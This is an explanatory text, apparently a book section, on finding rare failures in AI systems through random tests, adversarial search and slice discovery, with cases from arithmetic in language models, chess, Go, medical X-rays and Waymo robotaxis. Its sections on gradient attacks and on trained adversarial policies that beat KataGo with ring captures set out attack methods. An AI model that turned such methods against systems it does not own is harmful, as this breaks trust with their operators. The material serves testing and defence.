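The networks so far did only arithmetic, but in *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked each model to add 100 pairs of random numbers and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

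Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries when a column sums to 9, or fails to carry when a column sums to 10, as in an answer to 11 + 19 that begins with a 2. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

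Some misalignments seem to come from how a model reads numbers. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with any one or two left over in a shorter group at the end. It was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. But this can't be the whole cause, since the models that read one digit at a time tended to misalign numbers more often overall.

For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple model. Suppose a sum has n columns that total 9 or 10, counting any carry that comes in, and the language model gets each of them wrong with probability p, independently of the others. If it makes no other mistakes, the chance of a correct answer is

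(1 − p)^n.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline in this way. If p is 1%, a 20-digit sum with four such columns is right 96% of the time, and a 100-digit sum with twenty is right 82% of the time. To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and recorded how many of those columns each model got right before its first close carry error. The results often fit the formula well, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column.

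These errors cluster in borderline columns, but such columns don't always cause errors. In this experiment, the errors therefore appear less systematic than the Pentium's. But an unknown rule that depended on the neighbouring digits could produce the same pattern while making the model fail on the same sums every time. Asking the model for each sum repeatedly would help to show whether its errors follow such a rule.

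The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current systems. Even then, letting a model run its own programs was an easy remedy. With this ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly every sum right, and failed only when it didn't run a program or miscopied the program's answer.

### Chess endgames with known answers

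Chess allows a more complete test, because computers have worked out the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used databases of these results, called endgame tablebases, to check Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then explores the most promising lines of play.

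Haque and colleagues went through every position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a mistake whenever the program threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. These are some of the results for the stronger of the two networks they tested, with and without a search of 400 simulations per move:

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with search |
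|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen against king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Two kings, each with a rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| King and queen against king and rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and pawn against king and queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Two kings, each with a pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Even in the last of these endgames, the full program chose correctly in 99.991% of positions, but its mistakes were unevenly spread. In queen against rook, Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by the number of moves to checkmate, and the network alone tended to do worse in groups with fewer positions. Only 3.4% of the positions in this endgame are draws, and the network got about 2% of those wrong, roughly eight times its average error rate for the endgame.

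One would expect this if the network learned least from the positions it saw least often. However, Haque and colleagues counted how many positions of each kind exist, and left counting how many appeared in the training games to future work. A kind of position that exists in large numbers might still be rare in play.

Search corrected all the network's mistakes in positions close to checkmate and most of its other mistakes, but it occasionally introduced a new one. In one position, the network alone preferred a winning pawn move, but the search chose a king move that only drew, and it took about 2,700 simulations to return to the pawn move.

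### Nim and parity

In other games, the difficulty lies in the winning rule. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter overall wins. A player can find out who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each place. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, for example, there are two 1s in each of the three places, so the player to move is losing.

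The parity of a count is whether it is even or odd. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because seeing only some of the digits doesn't help, since a single hidden digit can turn an even count into an odd one. A network that has learned to use some of the digits therefore does no better than one that has learned nothing, so training gives little indication of how to improve it.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used the same general method as Leela Chess Zero to train a program to play Nim. They had expected that such a program could handle 50 heaps or more, but it became proficient only with fewer than ten. On larger boards, its network was no better than chance at judging who was winning. Changing the training settings made little difference.

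Zhou and Riis describe a board on which a tester could miss even a failure that extensive. It has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player should take both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter, and because 100 is even, the first player will take the last one and win. A program that had memorised only this opening move would win every game in which it went first. But if it took over partway through someone else's game, with the heap of two and 57 heaps of one left, it would need to know whether the number of single counters was odd or even.

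Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that could arise. Self-play mainly trains champions, because a strong player steers the game towards familiar positions. Leela Chess Zero beats any human, but in a position from a game against the chess program Stockfish, it couldn't find a forced checkmate in five moves, even after examining more than a million positions.

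### What the average leaves out

Standard training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. If a network is wrong on only one input in a million, correcting that error can lower the average only slightly, so a shortcut that works on all the other inputs has almost as low a loss as the real rule.

Quirke and colleagues found such a shortcut in networks that both add and subtract. When the first digit of the question is an 8 or a 9, the network is biased towards a positive answer before it has processed the second number. For a random first number that starts with a 9, a positive answer is right about 95% of the time. The network kept using the shortcut even though the shortcut made a very low loss harder to reach.

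Training can even damage a perfect solution. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Van den Broeck set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solved logic problems of a certain type exactly. After he trained it on examples of the same type, it no longer solved them exactly.

György and colleagues think the errors come from the goal of training. Statistical learning aims for a low average loss under some distribution of inputs. They argue that systems meant to reason reliably need exact learning, which aims for a correct answer on every valid input.

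Their main example is a comparison of two numbers. One rule outputs 1 if the first number is greater than the second, and another outputs 1 if it is greater or equal. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. For random 32-bit numbers that happens once in 4.3 billion pairs, and until such a pair appears in the training data, no learner can tell which rule produced the answers. More generally, if two rules disagree on a share r of the inputs, a learner that has seen fewer than

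1/(2r)

random examples will fail to identify at least one of the rules with a probability of 25% or more. For the 32-bit comparison, that is about 2.1 billion examples. The usual explanation for such failures, that the training data didn't cover the input space, doesn't quite fit here. Every pair of numbers had the same chance of being included, and each rule gives both answers about equally often.

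György and colleagues prove that many common learners can't favour the right rule. Swapping the two numbers and also the two possible answers turns "greater" into "greater or equal", so a learner that treats the two numbers alike and the two answers alike can't favour either rule. Simple neural networks trained in the standard way are learners of this kind, and a similar result holds for transformers.

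### Can targeted training remove the clusters?

György and colleagues consider the objection that current methods may eventually remove every mistake that matters, as developers keep finding weaknesses and adding training data to fix them. They reply that researchers have kept finding new failures of the same sort after each round of fixes, and that even a very unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

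Their own results give the objection some support, however. The 2.1 billion examples are necessary only if the examples are random. For a particular type of learner, which draws the widest possible boundary between the two answers, György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to learn any rule of this kind exactly, where d is the number of input bits. Two 32-bit numbers have 64 bits, so 130 examples would do. (A neural network would probably learn very little from so few.)

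Changing the content of the training examples can also help. In earlier experiments, transformers learned to solve logic puzzles from one generator almost perfectly but failed on similar puzzles from another. György and colleagues trained a transformer on puzzles with each step of the reasoning written out. It scored 100% on puzzles from the first generator and 99.9% on those from the second, which they point out is still not exact.

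The theorem is a strong argument against relying on ever more random data, and a much weaker one against training on selected cases or giving a model a calculator. The two-layer addition networks learned by ordinary statistical training and appear to have found a method that works for every carry. But Quirke and colleagues knew in advance which sums are difficult, because addition is well understood. Nobody has a comparable list of difficult cases for most of what people ask language models to do. Bie and colleagues doubt that correcting weaknesses one by one can produce a reliable general-purpose system. In Shintani's experiment, even a network that only had to add small numbers needed a new diagnosis after every repair, because each problem had masked the next.

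## How does adversarial search find failures that random tests miss?

When nobody can list the difficult inputs in advance, testers can use a program to search for failures. In adversarial search, the tester chooses inputs to cause a failure, guided by earlier results or the system's internals.

### A network with no errors in 20 million tests

The cleanest example is an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; originally *Adversarial Spheres*), where a network has to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres have the same centre in a 500-dimensional space, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. Each point is a list of 500 numbers.

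A network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 10 million new points from each of the two spheres. The 3/n bound puts its failure rate below about 1.5 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors using gradients. The gradient of the network's loss shows which small change to an input would increase the loss fastest. The search starts from a random point, takes a small step in that direction and moves the point back onto its sphere. It repeats this up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error. Because the point stays on its sphere, the right answer never changes, and the random test could have drawn any point the search visits.

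On the inner sphere, the search found errors an average of 0.18 from its starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical input is therefore much closer to an error than to any other input in a random test of that size.

### Why the errors are close but hard to hit

Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit on how far away the errors can be. For a given failure rate, errors are farthest from typical points when they all lie in one cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut would slice off. If the failure rate on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is μ, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

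z/√n.

Here a normally distributed quantity has probability μ of being more than z standard deviations above its mean. For a rate of one in 10 million, z is 5.2, so the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.23.

The formula works because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all the surface is therefore very close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. On an ordinary globe the size of the Earth, a cap around the North Pole containing one ten-millionth of the surface would have a radius of 4 km, and a typical point would be about 10,000 km from the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface would reach south to latitude 13° north, only about 1,500 km from the equator.

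The limit on the distance to an error grows very slowly as errors become rarer. It is 0.10 at a failure rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million, so doubling it requires about 10,000 times fewer errors.

Random tests still miss the errors because reaching them requires moving in a particular direction. A step of 0.18 in a random direction typically takes a point only 0.008 closer to a given pole. Adversarial search uses the gradient to choose its direction.

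A simpler network shows how a system can learn the wrong numbers and still almost always give the right answer. It multiplies the squares of a point's 500 coordinates by 500 learned numbers, adds the results and compares the total with 1. It is perfect only if every multiplier lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 60% of the multipliers were outside this range, but the network's estimated failure rate was at most one in 100 billion. For a typical point, the errors from multipliers that are too high and too low cancel out. An adversarial search can find a failure by looking for a point that lies mostly along the directions where the multipliers are too high. These errors were not inevitable, since the same kind of network got all 500 multipliers right when trained on 50 million points.

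The main objection is that real data may not be shaped like a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a failure rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The shape of the data therefore didn't force this network's errors to be so close. Other researchers had already made image classifiers more robust by training them on such errors, without reducing the ordinary failure rate. So the theorem explains the spheres well but at most part of what happens with images.

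### How a search knows it is getting closer

Gradient search needs access to the network's internals and an output that changes smoothly with the input. Other systems need another way to guide the search. In the earlier example of a circuit that gets only x − x wrong, all unequal pairs look the same to a tester who sees only whether each answer is right, so the tester has to find an equal pair by chance, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts.

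Suppose the tester also counts the bits in which the two numbers differ, about 16 for a random pair. The search flips one random bit of x at a time, keeps the change if the count falls, and reaches an equal pair after about 110 tests on average. But to choose this count, the tester had to suspect that similar numbers might cause failures.

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes random changes to inputs, records which parts of the code each input reaches, and keeps those that reach new code as starting points for further changes. Suppose a program compares a 32-bit input x with another 32-bit number one byte at a time, and moves on only when the bytes match. Each match then runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. If it replaces one random byte of x at a time, it needs about 1,024 attempts to find each match, or about 4,100 for all four. If the program compares all 32 bits in one step, the fuzzer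 has no partial progress to record and needs billions of attempts.

A tester can also use knowledge of the design. William Kahan's division test program, which Edelman thought could have caught the Pentium bug, chooses operands that bring the remainder close to a boundary in the lookup table, where the quotient digit changes and a misplaced boundary would cause errors. The correct boundaries follow from the mathematics of the division method, so the test doesn't depend on the designers' beliefs about which table entries a division can reach. With the Pentium bug, errors were about 45,000 times as frequent for Coe's divisors as for random operands, though he identified those divisors only after the bug was known.

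These are the main methods and what they need:

| Method | What the tester needs | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary tests, such as Kahan's | Knowledge of the design | Places where one case gives way to another |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A record of which code runs | Code that no earlier input reached |
| Gradient search | The internals of a neural network | The change that raises the loss fastest |
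| Trained opponent | A copy of the system to play against | Wins and losses |
| Score-based search | A simulator and a measure of closeness to failure | Predicted scores of untested inputs |
| Questions written by a language model | Past failures and a source of right answers | Similarity to past failures |

An adversarial search can use several different signals from the same system to choose its inputs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that predict the next chess move. An opponent plays only legal moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply. One version of the opponent chooses the move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another uses a probe, a small program that estimates the board position from the model's internals, and chooses the move that makes this estimate least accurate. A third chooses the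 legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This leads to unfamiliar positions but doesn't aim directly at an error.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They could run its neural network on any position but didn't use its gradients.

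Researchers attacked KataGo with another Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When looking ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so it trained against earlier, weaker versions first and then moved on to stronger ones.

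A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the team stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The unpatched version lost 72% of 50 games even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

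In the losing positions, a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

People can learn the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

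KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used 32 visits. But after further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first defence, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original type was the cause of the failures.

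| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More positions in training, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
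| Nine rounds of training | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

(In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then prevents it from capturing back.)

The defences helped. The new attacker almost stopped winning against the nine-round defender once that defender looked further ahead. But the new attacker still needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, and the gift attack only 6%. Each defence worked well against the rings it had trained on but failed on rings of a slightly different size or shape, although a human would find them all about equally easy to handle.

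Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. Zhou and Riis made a similar argument. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program secure. The obstacle is that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Their results cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024.

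*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that takes less compute and needs neither gradients nor a trained opponent. It builds a varied collection of situations that the system handles badly.

### Searching with a simulator and a score

Self-driving cars and robots rarely face an opponent who wants them to fail, so testers may want to look for failures that ordinary conditions could cause. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures in world models, which predict what happens after a robot or game character acts. A planner that relies on a bad prediction may choose a bad action.

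The BasinLens method needs only a numerical measure of how wrong the prediction was in each test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick untested inputs where the predicted error is large or the model's estimate is uncertain. It also takes the worst inputs found so far and changes one setting at a time, such as the robot's starting position, to another permitted value.

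In the main experiment, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a goal from one of 12,016 possible starting conditions. With 64 tests per run, BasinLens found a prediction error above a chosen threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. A standard method that uses only the statistical model found one in 40.6% of runs, a difference from BasinLens that could be chance. Judging by the random runs, roughly one starting condition in 550 produced an error above the threshold, so this experiment provides little evidence about finding one-in-a-billion failures.

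The error measurements are partly random, so the worst results in any search will be partly due to chance. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the selected tests with new random seeds. The average error was 1.311, only moderately above the 1.186 for the default starting condition. In another experiment, they took the worst inputs and changed one setting by one step. The average error for these neighbouring inputs was 1.252, about twice the error around randomly chosen inputs, which suggests that the search had found whole regions of bad predictions. On some other tasks, including four studies of Atari games, random search or the standard method did best.

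The score has to point towards failure for any of this to work. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, make this condition precise. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to produce plausible driving inputs together with the resulting behaviour. They then multiply the probability of each scenario by e^(βS), where S is its predicted closeness to failure and β sets the strength of the effect, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If failures receive on average r times the multiplier that other scenarios receive, a failure rate of p becomes

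pr/(pr + 1 − p).

A failure that occurs once in a million scenarios would then occur in about one in a thousand selected scenarios if r is 1,000, and in half of them if r is a million. If failures score no higher than other scenarios, r is 1 and the search finds failures no more often than random testing. The simulator checks each selected scenario, so a poor diffusion model can waste tests but can't produce a false failure.

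DiffTilt's results were mixed. One requirement was that five cars in a line keep a minimum distance for 50 seconds. DiffTilt found a violation in all ten runs, after 10 to 18 simulations on average, while a leading competitor, FReaK, needed about 110. But DiffTilt's count excludes the 4,000 examples used to train its diffusion model, which can be reused for other requirements on the same system. When trained on only 500 examples, DiffTilt found a violation in five or six of ten runs.

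DiffTilt never found a violation of three requirements for an automatic transmission, though FReaK always did. Two of the requirements concerned how long a gear stays engaged. Since gears change in jumps, many different inputs receive the same score, so the scores don't show which input is closer to failure. DiffTilt also succeeded in every run of a test with a tractor and trailer, but "failure" there meant reaching the goal, so the result shows that it can find rare manoeuvres rather than faults.

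### Test questions written by a language model

No simulator exists for most of what people ask language models, but another language model can write the questions. In *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind project, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write questions to test the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A statistical model uses earlier answers from Flash and other models to predict which existing questions Flash will get wrong. Gemini 3 Pro receives several of these questions, with instructions to work out what they have in common and write a harder one. Another version also specifies a new topic each time, because otherwise the new questions tend to resemble the examples.

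On school mathematics, the two versions produced wrong answers to 28% and 31% of questions, compared with 7% when Gemini 3 Pro had no guidance. The choice of examples mattered, since randomly chosen ones gave only 6%. On questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning, the first version reached 40%, but the version with new topics reached only 26%, below the 30% for unguided questions. (These figures are for the simpler of two ways of representing the questions.)

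Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the reference answers. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of them by hand and found eight wrong. The tested model had given the same wrong answer on five of these, so the comparison would miss those failures, and it was right on one, which the comparison would wrongly count as a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method underestimates the number of failures. The check supports this, but eight wrong answers are limited evidence.

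These percentages measure how efficiently the method finds failures. They are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to be difficult.

### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed failure on a valid input proves that the system is not always right, but it doesn't show how often users will meet the problem. With the simpler sphere network, they would practically never meet it as long as the inputs are random. In Go, the opponent chooses half the moves, so anyone who knows about the rings can make them appear in almost every game.

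A search that finds nothing proves much less. The 3/n bound applies only to random tests, so adversarial tests that find no failures give no bound on the failure rate unless the tester corrects for how the search chose its inputs. The result shows only that this method found no failures with this budget and these starting points.

Several of the searches described here missed failures that existed. In one of its unsuccessful tests, DiffTilt found no way for a car to exceed 120 mph within 20 seconds, but FReaK found one after about five simulations. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those defenders look robust. The attacker from round nine then beat all of those defenders, even when they looked many moves ahead. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers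 had got stuck during training.

Gilmer and colleagues also repeated their experiment with spheres of fewer dimensions. Below 100 dimensions, their search eventually stopped finding errors from any of its 100 starting points, though they point out that errors may still exist. A deliberately hidden trigger can be even harder to find, because its designer can make sure that nearby inputs show no sign of it.

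## How are failing subgroups found when nobody has named them?

A successful search gives the tester a collection of failures. To fix them or warn users, someone still has to work out what the failures have in common. Researchers in medical imaging call one version of this problem hidden stratification. A single diagnosis covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a classifier does badly on one of them with little effect on its overall score.

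*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a serious example in a neural network that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The researchers measured performance by the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 on this measure and a perfect network gets 1.

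The network scored 0.87 overall on collapsed lungs. A radiologist then reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The network scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and only 0.77 on those without.

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images were already being treated with a drain, so these cases dominated the overall score. The network had apparently learned to look partly for the drain. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, for whom a warning would have been most useful because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

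### Labels, audits and clusters

The radiologist found the problem by auditing errors, which works only if the auditor recognises the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried two other methods.

One method is for a specialist to list the subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. Researchers did this for a much more accurate network that detects hip fractures and scores 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those labelled "cervical" and 90.0% of those that were hard to see. These percentages imply that the network missed about twelve fractures, about seven of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical. This method can't find subgroups that the specialist hasn't thought of.

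The other method groups the images automatically. The team applied k-means clustering to the numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final answer. The algorithm assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. The team then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so anyone who looked at both clusters would probably have noticed the drains.

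The same method did not work on X-rays of limbs. The network scored 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease, but each kind was about equally common in both clusters. Clustering therefore recovered only one of the three subgroups the team already knew about.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless cars provide a well-documented example. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that the cars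 were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that the car was in the way. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

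The citations all date from a period of about seven weeks and amount to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, too few to stand out in an overall safety record. They were also rare among encounters with school buses. Reuters reported that Waymo said its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Shepardson, 2026). Encounters with stopped school buses were an obvious subgroup to check, but the failures came from a narrower group within it, in which the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

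Other counts are higher because they don't depend on Waymo linking a citation to this behaviour. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six more in Atlanta.

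The update did not end the violations. The Austin district counted five after Waymo announced the fix on 5 November, though some may have involved cars that did not have it yet. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district then lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. A test that short could easily miss a rare failure. Two or three more violations followed it, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

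At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. One slice can contain several unrelated faults, and repairing one leaves the others in place.

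In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after the software fix. It has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

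Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. In Austin, the cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, compared with Waymo's 24, but people drive past far more buses. A fair comparison needs the number of bus encounters for each group. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested this figure for every Waymo car.

### How automatic slice discovery works

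The simplest automatic method uses recorded attributes, such as the hospital, the type of scanner and the patient's age. A program calculates the error rate for each attribute and combination of attributes. The attributes describe every slice it finds. It can't find a slice that depends on something nobody recorded, such as the drains, which a radiologist had to label by hand. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that the failures that matter clinically don't always match the attributes available to developers.

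Another method groups inputs by their loss, so it needs no recorded attributes. However, a blurred image, a mislabelled image and an image of a rare disease may all have a high loss and nothing else in common.

*Domino* (2022) combines error with similarity. It has three steps:

1. A separate network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The network handles both images and text, so a photograph of a dog in snow should end up close to the phrase "a dog in the snow".
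2. A mixture model sorts the inputs into clusters, using both their positions and the system's errors.
3. The program describes each cluster with phrases whose embeddings lie close to it.

The second step is the main difference from ordinary clustering. In a simplified version, each cluster has a share w of the inputs, a centre, a spread and an error rate e. The probability that an input belongs to a cluster is proportional to

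w × (density of the cluster at the input's position) × (e if the system got the input wrong, 1 − e if it got it right).

The program starts with rough clusters and calculates these probabilities for every input. It then uses them to update each cluster's share, centre, spread and error rate, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing much.

Suppose that, based on its position alone, an image is equally likely to belong to either of two clusters. The system gets 2% of the first cluster wrong and 40% of the second. If it got this image wrong, the probability that the image belongs to the second cluster is 0.40/(0.02 + 0.40), or 95%. If it got the image right, the probability is 38%. Errors therefore tend to be placed in the same cluster, but only if the inputs are also similar.

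Domino needs access only to the tested system's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Researchers can compare such methods by setting up a model that does badly on a known subgroup, or slice, and checking whether each method finds it. *Domino* reports that both its embeddings and its mixture model outperformed earlier methods, but leaves slices with a weak effect for future work.

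All these methods can find only slices that the embedding separates. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a problem with clustering by a network's own embeddings: training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation. If a scanner leaves a faint texture that causes errors, the embeddings may not capture it, in which case images from that scanner will be scattered among the others. Using a separate network, as Domino does, avoids the tested system's blind spots, but the separate network may have its own.

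### Ten errors among 100,000 inputs

The chest X-ray network made plenty of errors to group, but a system with 99.99% accuracy makes only about ten in 100,000 labelled inputs. An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, and ten points are far too few to estimate the centre and spread of even one cluster in so many dimensions. A person who looked at the ten errors might notice a pattern, but it could be a coincidence, because people can find something in common among almost any three or four images.

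Wrong labels make this worse. If the labellers made one mistake in 1,000, the test set contains about 100 wrong labels. Nearly all of these will look like system errors, and they will outnumber the real ones ten to one. A program that searches for clusters of errors may then find the kinds of input that confuse the labellers rather than the system.

Collecting 1,000 errors would take about ten million labelled inputs. Adversarial search can produce failures with less labelling, but the kinds of failures it finds will depend on which inputs it covers.

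### A hundred false alarms

A program that examines many slices will find some that look bad by chance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 slices defined by one attribute, 760 defined by two and 9,120 defined by three, or almost 10,000 in all. Suppose the program flags a slice when chance alone would produce an error count that high less than 1% of the time. Even if the system has no weak slices, the program will flag about 100. If five slices are weak and the program catches all of them, about 95% of the slices it flags will still be false alarms.

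The hip fractures show how much the number of subgroups examined matters. If every fracture were equally likely to be missed, a particular subgroup with 13% of the fractures would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of containing seven or more of the twelve misses. The specialist had named only nine subgroups, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A search through 10,000 subgroups of that size would find two or three with that many misses by chance.

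One way to limit false alarms is to use a stricter threshold. If the tester flags only results that luck would produce less than one time in a million, the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 slices is at most 1%. But with ten errors in total, a slice that holds 1% of the inputs would need to contain at least five of them to be flagged, so the tester would miss most weak slices.

The better solution is to test each flagged slice on fresh data. The original data can't confirm it, because the program chose the slice for looking bad in that data. Confirmation can take few new labels if the tester can collect inputs from the slice directly. Suppose the system normally fails on 0.01% of inputs but is suspected of failing on 10% of those in a flagged slice. Fifty new inputs from the slice have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one failure if the suspicion is right, and a 0.5% chance if the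 slice is no worse than average. Checking all 105 flagged slices would take 5,250 new labels and would probably leave the five real ones and at most one false alarm.

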